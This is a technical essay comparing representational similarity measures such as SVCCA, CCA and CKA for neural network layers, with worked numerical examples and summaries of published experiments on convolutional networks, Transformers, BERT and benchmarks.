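Kornblith and colleagues' argument from training is based on the fact that gradient descent learns faster along directions with larger variance. Suppose the next layer learns a linear readout of X by gradient descent on the squared error. Each step multiplies the remaining error along singular direction i by 1 − ηλ_i, where η is the step size and λ_i is the variance along that direction. With network A's variances of 900 and 100 and a step size of 0.001, one step leaves 10 per cent of the error along the cat–dog direction and 90 per cent along the indoor–outdoor direction. After ten steps, almost no error remains along the cat–dog direction, but 35 per cent remains along the indoor–outdoor direction. If training stops early, the readout may barely use the indoor–outdoor direction.

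Networks with several linear layers show a similar order. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) describes how they learn the singular values of the training data from largest to smallest, with a plateau before each new one. But the order depends on the optimiser. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) shows that under ordinary gradient descent, the time to learn a singular value is inversely proportional to its size. Under spectral gradient descent, an idealised form of the Muon optimiser, all the singular values grow at the same rate, so the smallest are learned first. This weakens the argument from training for networks trained that way.

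Large components also recur across training runs. Kornblith and colleagues took the singular directions of a layer in one network and multiplied each by the Gram matrix of the same layer in another network, trained from a different random start. If the second network has the same component with the same variance, this stretches the direction by that variance without turning it. They found that this was roughly true only for the largest components. In the last layer before the classifier, which has 64 neurons, the two networks shared about ten dimensions, which matches the number of classes in the data. *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* (2024) reports a related result for weights rather than activations, whose leading directions were similar when only the random start changed.

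As a result, a variance-weighted score will tend to be high for networks trained on the same task, whatever their small components do.

Another reason to count scale is that it affects the distances between examples. The squared distance between two examples is a sum over components, where component i contributes its variance times the squared difference between the examples' values in u_i. The squared distance between examples 1 and 4 in network A is 1,000, and the cat–dog component contributes 900 of it. Kornblith and colleagues argue that such distances are meaningful because methods that transfer the style of one image to another compare activations in this way.

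### The objection that scale need not track use

*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) helps clarify the disagreement by comparing linear readouts from the two layers. It takes the best linear readout of a random target pattern from each layer and averages the agreement between the two outputs over many targets. If the readout has to keep its weights small, this average is CKA, once normalised. The average is instead the mean squared CCA score if the readout has to keep its output small but can use weights of any size.

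This is because a readout needs large weights to read a small component. Suppose the target is an equal mix of network A's two patterns. A readout with a penalty on its weights returns them in the ratio 9 to 1, while one with a penalty on its output returns equal amounts. So whether scale should count depends on whether the next layer is penalized for large weights.

An invertible linear map of a layer's representations need not change what the network computes, because the next layer's weights can undo it. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) shows that in networks with two linear layers, the hidden layer's Gram matrix can change almost arbitrarily while the output stays the same. In one example, the weights were chosen so that the hidden representations of the training items formed the shape of an elephant.

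Networks with ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs, have less freedom, but they have enough to change CKA:

- Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 makes its contribution to the Gram matrix 100 times larger.
- Duplicating a neuron and halving the outgoing weights of both copies doubles its contribution. *Contravariance Theory* analyses both of these changes as ways of reweighting the same underlying features.
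- Adding a neuron with no outgoing weights can introduce a large component that the network doesn't use at all.

None of these changes affects the output. The last is the hardest to reconcile with weighting by variance, because CKA could then depend mostly on something that has no effect on the network's behaviour. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives an upper bound on CKA for two representations that are identical except that one also carries very strong irrelevant noise in many dimensions. The bound is on the order of √(k/n), where k is the number of dimensions in the clean representation and n is the number of examples. With 10 dimensions and 1,000 examples, that is about 0.1.

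### Does training tie scale to use?

These constructions are possible, but training may not produce them, and Braun and colleagues give a reason. They add random noise to the weights of their linear networks and ask which solutions lose the least accuracy. Noise in the second layer's weights increases the error more when the hidden activations are large, and noise in the first layer's weights increases it more when the second layer's weights are large. The expected extra error is proportional to the sum of the squared activations and the squared second-layer weights, plus a constant.

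Consider a single hidden component with singular value h, which the next layer multiplies by a weight v. Its effect on the output is s = hv, and scaling h up and v down by the same factor leaves s unchanged. A linear network that is as robust as possible to noise in its weights minimizes h² + v², which makes h and v both equal to √s. The component's variance, h², therefore equals s, the strength of its effect on the output, and every such network trained on the same data has the same hidden Gram matrix.

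This is a good argument for CKA's weights where it applies. The common training penalty on large weights has a similar effect. Braun and colleagues also tested ReLU networks trained on handwritten digits from small initial weights. When they rescaled or duplicated neurons, or added unused ones, the altered networks lost accuracy faster under weight noise than the originals. But neither accuracy on new data nor robustness to input noise constrains the representation in this way, and Braun and colleagues describe the link between scale and use as an inductive bias, not a general principle.

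An ordinary trained network can give very different variances to two features that affect its outputs equally strongly, whereas the linear theory predicts equal variances. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to classify its inputs by two independent features. The easy feature is a linear function of the input, and the hard one is highly nonlinear. The network learns both perfectly, and its final layer classifies both linearly, but the easy feature explains over 50 per cent of the variance in the layer before and the hard one about 5 per cent. If each feature were a single component, the easy one would count about a hundred times as much in the squared variances that CKA uses.

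Part of the gap comes from the order of learning. The gap narrowed but didn't close when the network learned the hard feature first. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) reports that variance also depends on how common a feature is in the training data and where in the input it appears. The effect of learning order complicates the argument from gradient descent, because a component may be large because the network learned it early, which doesn't show that the network relies on it more.

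Lampinen and colleagues don't conclude that one should ignore variance. The two-feature network has only two outputs, so at most two dimensions of the layer before them can affect its behaviour. Equal weights would keep the hard feature from being underweighted, but they would give the same weight to every irrelevant dimension that passes the cut-off.

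## When do SVCCA and CKA reach opposite verdicts on the same data?

SVCCA and CKA disagree most when a few components hold most of the variance and the two layers match well in only the large components or only the small ones. Ten components are enough to produce nearly opposite scores, which one can calculate by hand.

### Three pairs of layers

Layers X and Y each have ten components. The first has variance 100 and the other nine have variance 1 each, so the first holds 92 per cent of the total variance of 109. Only the singular directions differ across the three cases below.

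- In case A, X and Y share the dominant direction. Their minor directions have nothing in common.
- In case B, X and Y share the nine minor directions, and their dominant directions are unrelated.
- In case C, X and Y have the same ten directions, but X's dominant direction is a minor one in Y, and Y's dominant direction is a minor one in X.

Each direction in one layer is either identical to a direction in the other layer or uncorrelated with all of them, so every overlap is 1 or 0. (This requires at least 20 examples, because case A has 19 distinct directions and centring removes one dimension.) In case A, the overlap table has a single 1, in the top left corner. In case B, every diagonal entry is 1 except the top left, which is 0. Case C has eight 1s on the diagonal and two off it, which match each layer's dominant component to a minor component of the other.

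| Score | Case A: only the dominant direction shared | Case B: only the minor directions shared | Case C: all shared, dominant ones swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean squared | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| SVCCA, 99% cut-off | 0.11 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| SVCCA, 90% cut-off | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| CKA | 0.999 | 0.0009 | 0.02 |

The canonical correlations are all 1 or 0, so squaring doesn't change them, and the plain mean gives the same CCA and SVCCA scores.

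### Where the numbers come from

Plain CCA adds up the overlaps and divides by ten. The totals are 1, 9 and 10.

CKA multiplies each overlap by the variances of its two components, then adds the results. It divides this sum by 100² + 9 × 1² = 10,009, which is the same in every case because both layers always have the same variances. Case A has one matching pair, which contributes 100 × 100, so CKA is 10,000/10,009. Case B has nine pairs that contribute 1 each, so CKA is 9/10,009. The formula that Cloos and colleagues derived gives the same value for a layer whose dominant component has been replaced by noise. In case C, each of the two dominant directions contributes 100 × 1 and the other eight pairs contribute 1 each, so CKA is 208/10,009.

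Kornblith and colleagues object that CCA can give the same score to networks that match only in large components and networks that match only in small ones. If X and Y shared only one minor direction, CCA would be 0.10, the same as in case A, but CKA would be 0.0001 instead of case A's 0.999.

With a 99 per cent cut-off, SVCCA must keep components whose variances total at least 107.91. The dominant component and seven minor ones total only 107, so SVCCA keeps an eighth minor component in each layer and drops the ninth. Of the nine components kept in each layer, one matches in case A, eight match in case B, and all nine match in case C.

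The last two figures apply when SVCCA drops the same direction from both layers. The nine minor components have equal variances, so the choice is arbitrary. If SVCCA drops one shared direction from X and a different one from Y, its score falls to 7/9 = 0.78 in case B and 8/9 = 0.89 in case C. Exact ties are rare in real layers, but components near the cut-off often have similar variances, so small changes in the data can affect which ones SVCCA keeps.

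A 90 per cent cut-off requires a variance of only 98.1, which the dominant component alone exceeds. SVCCA therefore compares just one direction from each representation, giving 1 if they match, as in case A, and 0 if they don't. In all three cases this is close to the CKA score, because both scores depend almost entirely on the dominant components. The scores in the two SVCCA rows therefore differ about as much as the SVCCA scores at 99 per cent differ from the CKA scores.

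Deleting a component has a different effect from replacing it. If we delete X's dominant component and compare the result with the original X, CKA is 0.03 but plain CCA is 1.00, because CCA averages over the nine remaining directions, all of which have a match in X. If we delete the nine minor components instead, both scores round to 1.00. In *Geometric Stability* (2026), removing the leading component from synthetic representations lowered CKA sharply, while keeping only the 300 largest components of real representations left CKA at 0.972 for vision and 0.993 for language.

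### Moving the cut-off by one percentage point

The dominant component holds 91.7 per cent of the variance, so SVCCA keeps one component at a cut-off of 91 per cent and two at 92 per cent. The change from one component to two accounts for more than half of the difference in SVCCA score between the two rows in cases A and B, and for all of it in case C.

| Cut-off | Components kept | Case A | Case B | Case C |
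|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 92% | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 95% | 5 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 99% | 9 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 99.5% | 10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

When SVCCA keeps k components, the score is 1/k in case A and (k − 1)/k in case B. At a 92 per cent threshold both cases score 1/2, although the layers in case A share only their largest component and the layers in case B share everything except their largest. In case C, the score rises from 0 to 1 when each layer keeps its first minor component, provided that this component is the other layer's dominant direction.

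The jump can also occur with a fixed cut-off if the variances change. With a 90 per cent cut-off, SVCCA keeps a second component from a layer of this kind once the dominant variance drops below 81. Suppose Y's dominant variance in case C is 80 instead of 100. SVCCA now keeps two of Y's directions, and if the second is X's dominant direction, the SVCCA score rises from 0 to 1. CKA rises only from 0.021 to 0.023.

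The meaning of the cut-off matters as well, since one can apply it to the variances or, as in the appendix by Raghu and colleagues, to the singular values. The singular values here are 10 for the dominant component and 1 for each of the others, which add up to 19. Reaching 90 per cent of that sum takes 17.1, so the dominant component needs eight minor ones to go with it. A "90 per cent cut-off" thus keeps nine components under one rule and one component under the other:

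| 90% cut-off applied to | Components kept | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variances | 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Singular values | 9 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Researchers use both rules. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, keeps the components that explain 99 per cent of the variance. *The Curse of Zero Task Diversity* (2021), which compares transfer learning with meta-learning, describes its cut-off as 99 per cent of the variance but defines it with summed singular values. In this example, the choice hardly matters at 99 per cent, because the variance rule keeps nine components and the summed-singular-value rule keeps all ten.

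### How steep does the spectrum have to be?

CKA and CCA give different scores even when the dominant component has far less than 92 per cent of the variance. The next table varies the first component's variance in both layers and keeps the other nine at 1. Plain CCA stays at 0.10, 0.90 and 1.00 throughout.

| Variance of the first component | Its share of the total | CKA, case A | CKA, case B | CKA, case C |
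|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 25% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 53% | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 92% | 0.999 | 0.0009 | 0.02 |

The first component needs only a quarter of the variance to count as much in CKA as the other nine together. When it holds about half, CKA and CCA differ in case A by nearly as much as in the original example.

Cloos and colleagues found a similar dependence on variance when they optimised artificial data for a high CKA with a reference dataset. When the reference's two components had equal variances, the artificial data captured both at about the same rate. As they made the second component smaller, the artificial data captured it only at much higher CKA scores. Data optimised for Procrustes similarity still captured the smaller component effectively.

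### Conditions for agreement and conflict

A short formula covers cases A and B. Suppose the two layers have the same k variances, up to a common factor, and component i of X overlaps only with component i of Y. Call this overlap m_i and the average overlap m̄. Let p_i be component i's share of the summed squared variances. CKA is then the sum of p_i m_i, while mean squared CCA is m̄, so

CKA − CCA = sum over i of (p_i − 1/k) × (m_i − m̄)

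The first bracket is the difference between CKA's weight for the component and an equal weight. The second is the difference between the component's overlap and the average overlap. The scores can differ only if both brackets are nonzero for at least one component.

With **flat spectra**, all components have the same variance, so the first bracket is zero and CKA equals mean squared CCA whatever the overlaps are. SVCCA also agrees if its cut-off keeps every component, or if the components it drops match about as well as the ones it keeps.

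When the overlaps are equal, the second bracket is zero, no matter how steep the spectrum is. If all ten overlaps in the example were 0.6, CCA, CKA and SVCCA at either cut-off would also be 0.6.

The scores conflict only when the spectrum is steep and the overlaps change with rank. CKA is higher than CCA when the large components match better than the small ones, and lower when they match worse. For the variances in the example, cases A and B produce the largest possible gap in each direction under the formula's assumptions, about 0.90. The scores can still agree when the overlaps vary, if the dominant component happens to have an average overlap.

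Kang and colleagues constructed two models and compared them with a simulated brain. In all three, a component's variance fell as its rank to the power −1.2. Model 1 matched the brain mainly in components 1 to 3, and model 2 in components 4 to 6. The researchers set the overlaps so that model 2 had the higher SVCCA score, computed from the top ten components, but CKA would be much higher for model 1. If each model matched the brain perfectly in its three components and not at all in the others, both would have an SVCCA of 0.3, but CKA would be 0.91 for model 1 and 0.05 for model 2.

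SVCCA can reverse its own ranking of two models when researchers record only some of the neurons. With 30 sampled neurons and 200 stimuli, model 1 scored higher than model 2. Sampling mixes the smaller components with one another, so their estimated directions differ from the true ones. This lowered model 2's score because model 2 relied on smaller components. A case B match is therefore harder to detect than a case A match in brain recordings. This is less of a problem for artificial networks, where researchers can record every neuron.

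SVCCA and CKA scores can also differ in size and still support the same conclusion. *Erased, but Not Gone* compares networks made to forget part of their training data with a network retrained without that data. CKA and SVCCA gave similar patterns across layers, although SVCCA showed less variation among the early layers and a clearer difference at the penultimate one. The spectra don't have to be flat for the measures to agree in this way, because the scores only need to rise and fall together from layer to layer.

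### When the variances differ and the directions don't

Case C falls outside the formula because the matching components have different ranks. CKA is only 0.02 even though every overlap that could be 1 is 1. Whether the scores agree therefore also depends on whether the matching directions have similar relative variances in both layers.

The duplication of neurons described earlier produces case C exactly. Suppose a layer has ten ReLU neurons whose activations are uncorrelated and have variance 1. X is this layer with the first neuron replaced by 100 copies, each with a hundredth of the original outgoing weights. Y is the layer with the second neuron replaced in the same way instead. Both networks compute the same function as the original, and X and Y have the variances of case C. With 1,000 copies, CKA would be 0.002.

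Duplication in only one of the two layers is enough to lower CKA. If we compare X with the original ten-neuron layer, whose spectrum is flat, CCA is 1.00 and CKA is 0.34. *Contravariance Theory* uses this one-sided duplication to prove a similar result for representational similarity analysis, a close relative of CKA that correlates two tables of similarities between examples. Its score can also stay below a fixed limit less than 1 when two networks have the same features.

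Differences in scale also occur without deliberate duplication. Kornblith and colleagues found that the feed-forward and self-attention sublayers of Transformers represented features at different scales, a difference that CCA can't detect.

### What each score measures in the three cases

Mean squared CCA measures how much of the space of patterns the two layers share. In case A, X and Y share one of the ten patterns, so Y lacks most of what a linear readout can extract from X. In case B, they share nine. In case C, any linear readout of X has an exact equivalent in Y.

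SVCCA compares only the largest components of each layer. A 90 per cent cut-off keeps only the main pattern, while a 99 per cent cut-off keeps nearly everything.

CKA measures how similarly the two layers arrange the examples. In case A, if the dominant direction separates cats from dogs, both layers group cats together and dogs together, and the minor directions shift the examples only slightly. In case B, X might separate cats from dogs while Y separates indoor from outdoor photographs, so the overall arrangements differ even though the layers share the same minor directions.

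The readouts studied by Harvey and colleagues illustrate how CKA and CCA differ in case C. Suppose the target is an equal mix of the two directions, each dominant in one layer and minor in the other. With a penalty on the readout's weights, a readout from X returns the directions in the ratio 100 to 1 and a readout from Y returns them in the ratio 1 to 100, so the two outputs have a correlation of 0.02, about the same as CKA. With a penalty on the size of the output instead, both readouts return equal amounts and the correlation is 1, the same as CCA.

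A representation can therefore have a high CKA score and still fail to encode something specific. Cloos and colleagues optimised artificial data to match recordings from a monkey's frontal eye field, and CKA came close to 1. Yet a linear classifier trained on the artificial data was still worse than one trained on the recordings at telling whether the monkey had to attend to colour or motion. Cloos and colleagues attribute such failures to CKA's reliance on the largest components. This corresponds to case A, because components to which CKA gives little weight carry part of the instruction to the monkey.

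CCA and CKA both average over many possible targets, which is unnecessary for researchers who already know which target matters. Harvey and colleagues suggest that they could compare the readouts for that target alone. In case B, the readouts from X and Y agree perfectly if the target is one of the nine shared patterns, but if it is X's dominant pattern, the readout from Y captures none of it.

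## Which score agrees better with what trained networks do?

CKA agrees better than SVCCA with most tests on trained networks, but how much better depends on how each test defines similarity. CKA is far better at matching corresponding layers in convolutional networks trained from different random starts. This advantage disappears in Transformers, and CKA falls only slowly as small components that hold usable information are removed.

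No experiment can settle the question, because nobody knows the true similarity of two trained layers. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) points out that without an external criterion for a good score, researchers can only check a measure against controls within the comparison itself. *ReSi* distinguishes two kinds of control. In grounding by design, researchers train groups of networks that should be alike within a group and different between groups, so the test depends on how well they guess which networks are alike. In grounding by prediction, they check whether networks with more different outputs also have more different representations. However, outputs may differ because of the final classifier rather than the representation.

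### Finding the same layer in another network

In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues ran a test in which the correct answer was known by design. They trained ten copies of a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. For each layer of one copy, they found the most similar layer in another copy and counted the match as correct if both layers had the same position. With nine layers to choose from, guessing would be right 11 per cent of the time.

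CKA found the right layer in 99.3 per cent of cases. SVCCA with the usual 99 per cent cut-off found it in 9.9 per cent using the mean correlation and 15.1 per cent using the mean squared correlation. Kornblith and colleagues tried other cut-offs, but none revealed the layer structure. When they compared the small network with a residual network, only CKA showed a meaningful correspondence between layers.

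Plain CCA with the mean correlation was right only 1.4 per cent of the time. This is well below chance, so CCA must have consistently given the wrong layers higher scores. Chance matches are one likely cause. If each filter at each position counts as a neuron, the first layer has 16,384 neurons and the last convolutional layers have 2,304 each. For two unrelated layers, the expected mean squared CCA score is roughly the width of the wider layer divided by the number of examples. With 50,000 training images, that is 0.33 if one of the layers is the first and 0.05 if both are late. A late layer could therefore score higher with the first layer of another copy than with its own counterpart. But lower cut-offs leave fewer components to match by chance, and they didn't help SVCCA, so chance matches are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

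The copies also differ in most of their small components. In the last pooling layer, two copies share about ten large components out of 64. If those ten matched perfectly and the other 54 not at all, the mean squared CCA score would be 0.16. CKA gives most of its weight to the shared components.

Weighting by variance alone is not enough. Kornblith and colleagues also tested CKA's numerator without dividing by the norms of the two Gram matrices, and only 22.2 per cent of the layer matches were correct. Large activations in one layer raise this score regardless of which layer it is compared with. With linear regression, which weights one layer's components by variance and the other's equally, 45.4 per cent were correct.

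Kornblith and colleagues also computed CKA separately for the images of each class, and the results were similar to those for all images. The copies therefore arrange the images within a class in similar ways, so CKA's success is not explained only by every copy learning to separate the same ten classes.

CKA also agreed with a functional test. When Kornblith and colleagues made a network eight times as deep by repeating its layers, its accuracy fell. CKA rated more than half of the deeper network's layers as very similar to its last layer. Linear classifiers trained on each layer stopped improving less than halfway through the network, which suggests that the later layers added little.

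The layer-matching test assumes that a layer's position determines what it does, which is reasonable for copies of one network. But the test only checks which layer ranks first, so a measure can pass it even if its scores are all too high or too low.

### The lead disappears in Transformers

Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on ten Transformers trained to translate English into German. Each encoder had 12 sublayers, so guessing would be right 8 per cent of the time. A sublayer normalises its input, rescales each neuron separately, applies attention or a feed-forward network, and adds the result to the original input. The table gives the percentage of correct matches after each of these operations, with the convolutional network for comparison.

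| Measure | Convolutional network | After normalising | After rescaling | After attention or feed-forward | After adding the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean squared | 10.6 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 95.3 | 95.2 |
| SVCCA, mean | 9.9 | 78.2 | 83.0 | 89.5 | 75.9 |
| SVCCA, mean squared | 15.1 | 85.4 | 86.9 | 90.8 | 84.7 |
| CKA | 99.3 | 78.6 | 95.6 | 86.0 | 73.6 |
| CKA with an RBF kernel | 99.1 | 92.3 | 96.5 | 89.1 | 98.1 |

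(The RBF kernel here has a bandwidth of 0.4 times the median distance between examples.)

Every measure does far better than guessing. Averaged over the four positions, CKA is right 83 per cent of the time, mean-square SVCCA 87 per cent and mean-square CCA 92 per cent. CKA beats mean-square SVCCA only after the rescaling step. All the Transformer layers have the same width, so chance matches don't favour any layer. These results fit the idea that width was part of CCA's problem in the convolutional network.

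CCA also does better here than SVCCA. SVCCA differs only in discarding the smallest components first, so in these Transformers those components must have helped to identify the layer.

The rescaling step provides the clearest evidence for taking scale into account. Rescaling neurons is an invertible linear map, so CCA's result doesn't change, but CKA's improves from 78.6 to 95.6 per cent. The relative scale of the neurons therefore carries information about which layer they belong to, which CCA can't use.

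This Transformer result gets less attention than the 99.3 per cent, but it limits what one can conclude from the convolutional test. That test shows that SVCCA can fail badly, but it doesn't show that weighting singular values equally always will.

### Deleting components from BERT

A useful score should also drop when a representation loses information. Ding and colleagues tested this in 2021 on the last layer of BERT, which has 768 neurons. They deleted the layer's components one by one, starting with the smallest. At each stage they trained a linear classifier on the remaining components to distinguish positive from negative sentences in film reviews. Its probing accuracy was 80 per cent for the full layer, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

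To judge whether a drop in a score was large, Ding and colleagues used a baseline for each measure: the distance between the same layer in two copies of BERT trained from different seeds. They called a deletion detectable once it moved the layer further than this from its original state.

| Measure | Components deleted before the change is detectable | Probing accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
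| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

By the time the change shows up in CKA, only about 23 components remain and the classifier has lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. This follows from CKA's weights, because after a deletion CKA equals the square root of the remaining share of the summed squared variances. In the earlier example layer with variances of 1/i, deleting the 970 smallest of the 1,000 components would leave CKA at 0.99.

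PWCCA, a relative of SVCCA that uses unequal weights, has the opposite weakness. In the comparison of BERT's seventh layers described at the start, changing the seed affected PWCCA more than any change of layer did. For CKA, a change of three layers was enough to have a larger effect than changing the seed, and for Procrustes it took four or five. Ding and colleagues suggest that a new seed mostly alters unimportant components, which the layers of a single network pass on to one another. CCA-based measures may give these components too much weight.

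PWCCA's early reaction to deletion doesn't carry over to SVCCA. Ding and colleagues tested CKA, Procrustes, PWCCA and two forms of plain CCA, but not SVCCA, which would have failed the deletion test completely. As in the earlier deletion example, every surviving component has a perfect match in the original layer, so the score would stay at 1 until the last component was gone. (CCA-based measures can register a deletion only if they count the missing directions as correlations of zero.)

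Both tests treat a change of seed as unimportant. The next experiment shows that it sometimes matters a great deal.

### When a different seed changes behaviour

Ding and colleagues also compared distances with accuracy without using a threshold. They took the representation with the highest accuracy on some task as the reference, then ranked the others in the set separately by their distance from it and by their difference in accuracy. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated.

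| What varies | Accuracy measured on | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Sentiment of film reviews | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Seed and layer | Whether a text answers a question | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Seed and number of deleted components | Sentiment of film reviews | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Sentences with misleading word overlap | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
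| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonyms | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Numbers | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

CKA does best when the representations come from different layers, and PWCCA does best when they differ in deleted components or in the fine-tuning seed. Procrustes is close to the best measure in every case.

Plain CCA, which uses equal weights, tracked deletions no better than CKA. Both averaged a correlation of 0.75 over the five layers that Ding and colleagues tested. PWCCA's advantage on this test therefore came from its unequal weights.

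The fine-tuning experiment used 100 copies of BERT with the same pretraining, which other researchers had fine-tuned from different seeds to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies were about equally accurate on ordinary examples. But their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60 per cent on misleading pairs, in which the sentences share most of their words but neither follows from the other. Ding and colleagues computed the distances from ordinary examples only, and the distances still tracked accuracy on the misleading pairs.

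In this experiment, plain CCA had the highest average correlation, at 0.58. Its lead over CKA was largest in the last layer, where CCA reached 0.61 and CKA 0.19. In the sixth and seventh layers, CKA did about as well as CCA, with correlations around 0.65. The shared pretraining probably helped CCA. Copies that start from the same pretrained weights are likely to keep many of the same small components, so a difference in one of these components is more likely to be meaningful.

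This weakens the assumption that a good score should ignore the random seed. A measure that gave all 100 copies a similarity near 1 would pass the seed test but miss a large difference in behaviour.

None of the measures did well when both the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds varied. They also didn't do well on 100 image classifiers tested on corrupted photographs, where the correlations for CKA and Procrustes were both about 0.06.

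The ranking test is also limited because it measures behaviour only by accuracy. It treats two networks that are each right 80 per cent of the time as the same, even if they make entirely different mistakes.

### Optimising data for a high score

In 2024, Cloos and colleagues asked instead what a high score guarantees. They started with random numbers and adjusted them by gradient descent until their similarity to a set of brain recordings was close to 1. During this optimization, they trained linear classifiers on the artificial data to recover what the animal had seen or done. They used five sets of recordings, from tasks that included reaching in one of eight directions and viewing objects from eight categories.

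With the frontal eye field data described earlier, CKA came close to 1 while the classifier did worse on the artificial data than on the real recordings. The classifier did learn something from the artificial data, but a high CKA score doesn't guarantee that all the information is there. Unregularised linear regression had the same problem.

The threshold for a good score also varied by measure and dataset. Cloos and colleagues recorded the score at which a classifier's accuracy had risen 90 per cent of the way from chance to its accuracy on the real recordings. For one dataset from the prefrontal cortex, this score ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1 across six measures. With an angular version of Procrustes, a score above 0.5 may have been enough for that dataset, but the frontal eye field data required more than 0.8.

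They then optimised two scores at once to see which combinations are possible. For the frontal eye field data, a high Procrustes score implied a high CKA score, but CKA could be high while Procrustes was much lower. In a related result, Harvey and colleagues proved that if the Procrustes distance between two representations is small, their best linear readouts are close on average, but the reverse doesn't hold in general.

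Cloos and colleagues didn't test SVCCA, but its definition allows an even simpler way to get a high score. Artificial data with a single component would score 1 if that component lay anywhere in the space that SVCCA keeps from the recordings, because there would be only one canonical correlation to average, and it would be 1. A high SVCCA score is informative about decoding only if both representations keep a similar number of components.

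These experiments show what data can reach a given score, but trained networks with that score may be different, because gradient descent on a similarity score can produce data that no network would learn from a task. Cloos and colleagues also note that their results depend partly on the optimisation method. But the measures also disagreed about real networks. They ranked the networks differently when Cloos and colleagues compared recurrent networks trained on a task with recordings from monkeys doing the same task.

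### Changing CKA without changing the outputs

CKA can also be low for two representations that serve the next layer equally well. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, studied what happens when one group of examples moves away from the rest. Take a centred representation X and make a copy in which a share ρ of the examples has moved a distance c in some direction. As c grows, the CKA between X and the copy approaches

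ρ/(1 − ρ) × |m|² / (average of |x|²) × √(participation ratio of X)

where m is the mean of the moved examples before the move, and |x|² is the squared length of an example's activations. The formula follows from CKA's weights. The move creates a component that separates the moved examples from the others, and its variance grows with c². Eventually this component dominates the copy, and CKA depends only on how much of X's variance lies along the same pattern.

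Moving the representation of just one image far away from those of 9,999 others can bring CKA close to zero. CKA falls towards 0.0005 if the participation ratio is 25 and the representation had average length before it moved.

Davari and colleagues tested CKA on artificial data and on a trained network. They first generated two cubes of 10,000 random points each in 1,000 dimensions. As they moved one cube away from the other, CKA quickly dropped below 0.2, towards the limit of 0.11 given by the formula. They then took the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier and moved all the images of one class in a direction that didn't cross the boundaries between classes. CKA fell to nearly 0, although a single linear classifier could still sort both the original and the shifted representations with over 90 per cent accuracy.

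Davari and colleagues also retrained whole networks to keep the original outputs while producing a chosen pattern of CKA scores between layers. The original network was 85.9 per cent accurate. They could make all its layers score as similar at 85.5 per cent accuracy, or all score as different at 85.4 per cent. They also made the grid of scores form pictures of a Christmas tree, a carrot and a sword, with accuracies between 85.5 and 85.7 per cent. In the network whose layers all scored as similar, training had pushed some images of one class far from the others, much as in the formula, although the training objective didn't specify this.

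A defender of CKA could reply that these networks did change inside, and that a measure of internal similarity should register the change. That is a fair answer for many of the retrained networks, but it is less convincing when the examples move in a direction that the next layer ignores, because the move then doesn't affect anything the network computes afterward. Davari and colleagues say that many applications may never encounter such changes and that they don't want to cast doubt on CKA in general. They recommend caution mainly for networks whose training is unknown or uncontrolled, such as downloaded models.

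High CKA scores can also mislead. Davari and colleagues compared a network trained on correct labels with one trained on random labels and an untrained one. CKA was relatively high between their early layers, although the filters looked very different and were not equally useful to a linear classifier. Kornblith and colleagues had found much lower similarity between trained and untrained networks, so the problem doesn't arise in every network.

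SVCCA does not protect against this. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained 2,880 recurrent networks on each of several simple tasks, such as remembering three binary inputs. They excluded one type of network from one task because it failed to train properly. The remaining networks solved each task in much the same way, with similar arrangements of fixed points (states in which a network stays if its input doesn't change).

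SVCCA nevertheless grouped the networks by architecture and by activation function, and CKA gave similar results. In some cases a trained and an untrained network of the same type were more alike than two trained networks of different types. Both scores can therefore depend more on how a network is built than on what it has learned to do.

### Benchmarks since 2025

The current version of *ReSi*, from 2025, is the broadest comparison that includes both scores. It applies six tests to 24 similarity measures, using 14 architectures for graphs, language and images. Four of the tests use grounding by design, and two use grounding by prediction. One of the prediction tests compares the networks' outputs example by example, so unlike Ding and colleagues' ranking test, it can distinguish two networks that are equally accurate but make different mistakes.

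The table compares SVCCA and CKA on one network per domain: GraphSAGE for graphs, BERT for language and ResNet18 for images. The first two rows and the last row give rank correlations, and the other rows measure how well each score separates groups of networks. In every row, higher is better and 1 is perfect.

| Test | Graphs: SVCCA | Graphs: CKA | Language: SVCCA | Language: CKA | Images: SVCCA | Images: CKA |
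|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks differences in accuracy | 0.01 | 0.27 | −0.08 | −0.06 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Tracks differences in outputs | 0.23 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Separates true from random training labels | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Separates networks by reliance on a planted shortcut | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
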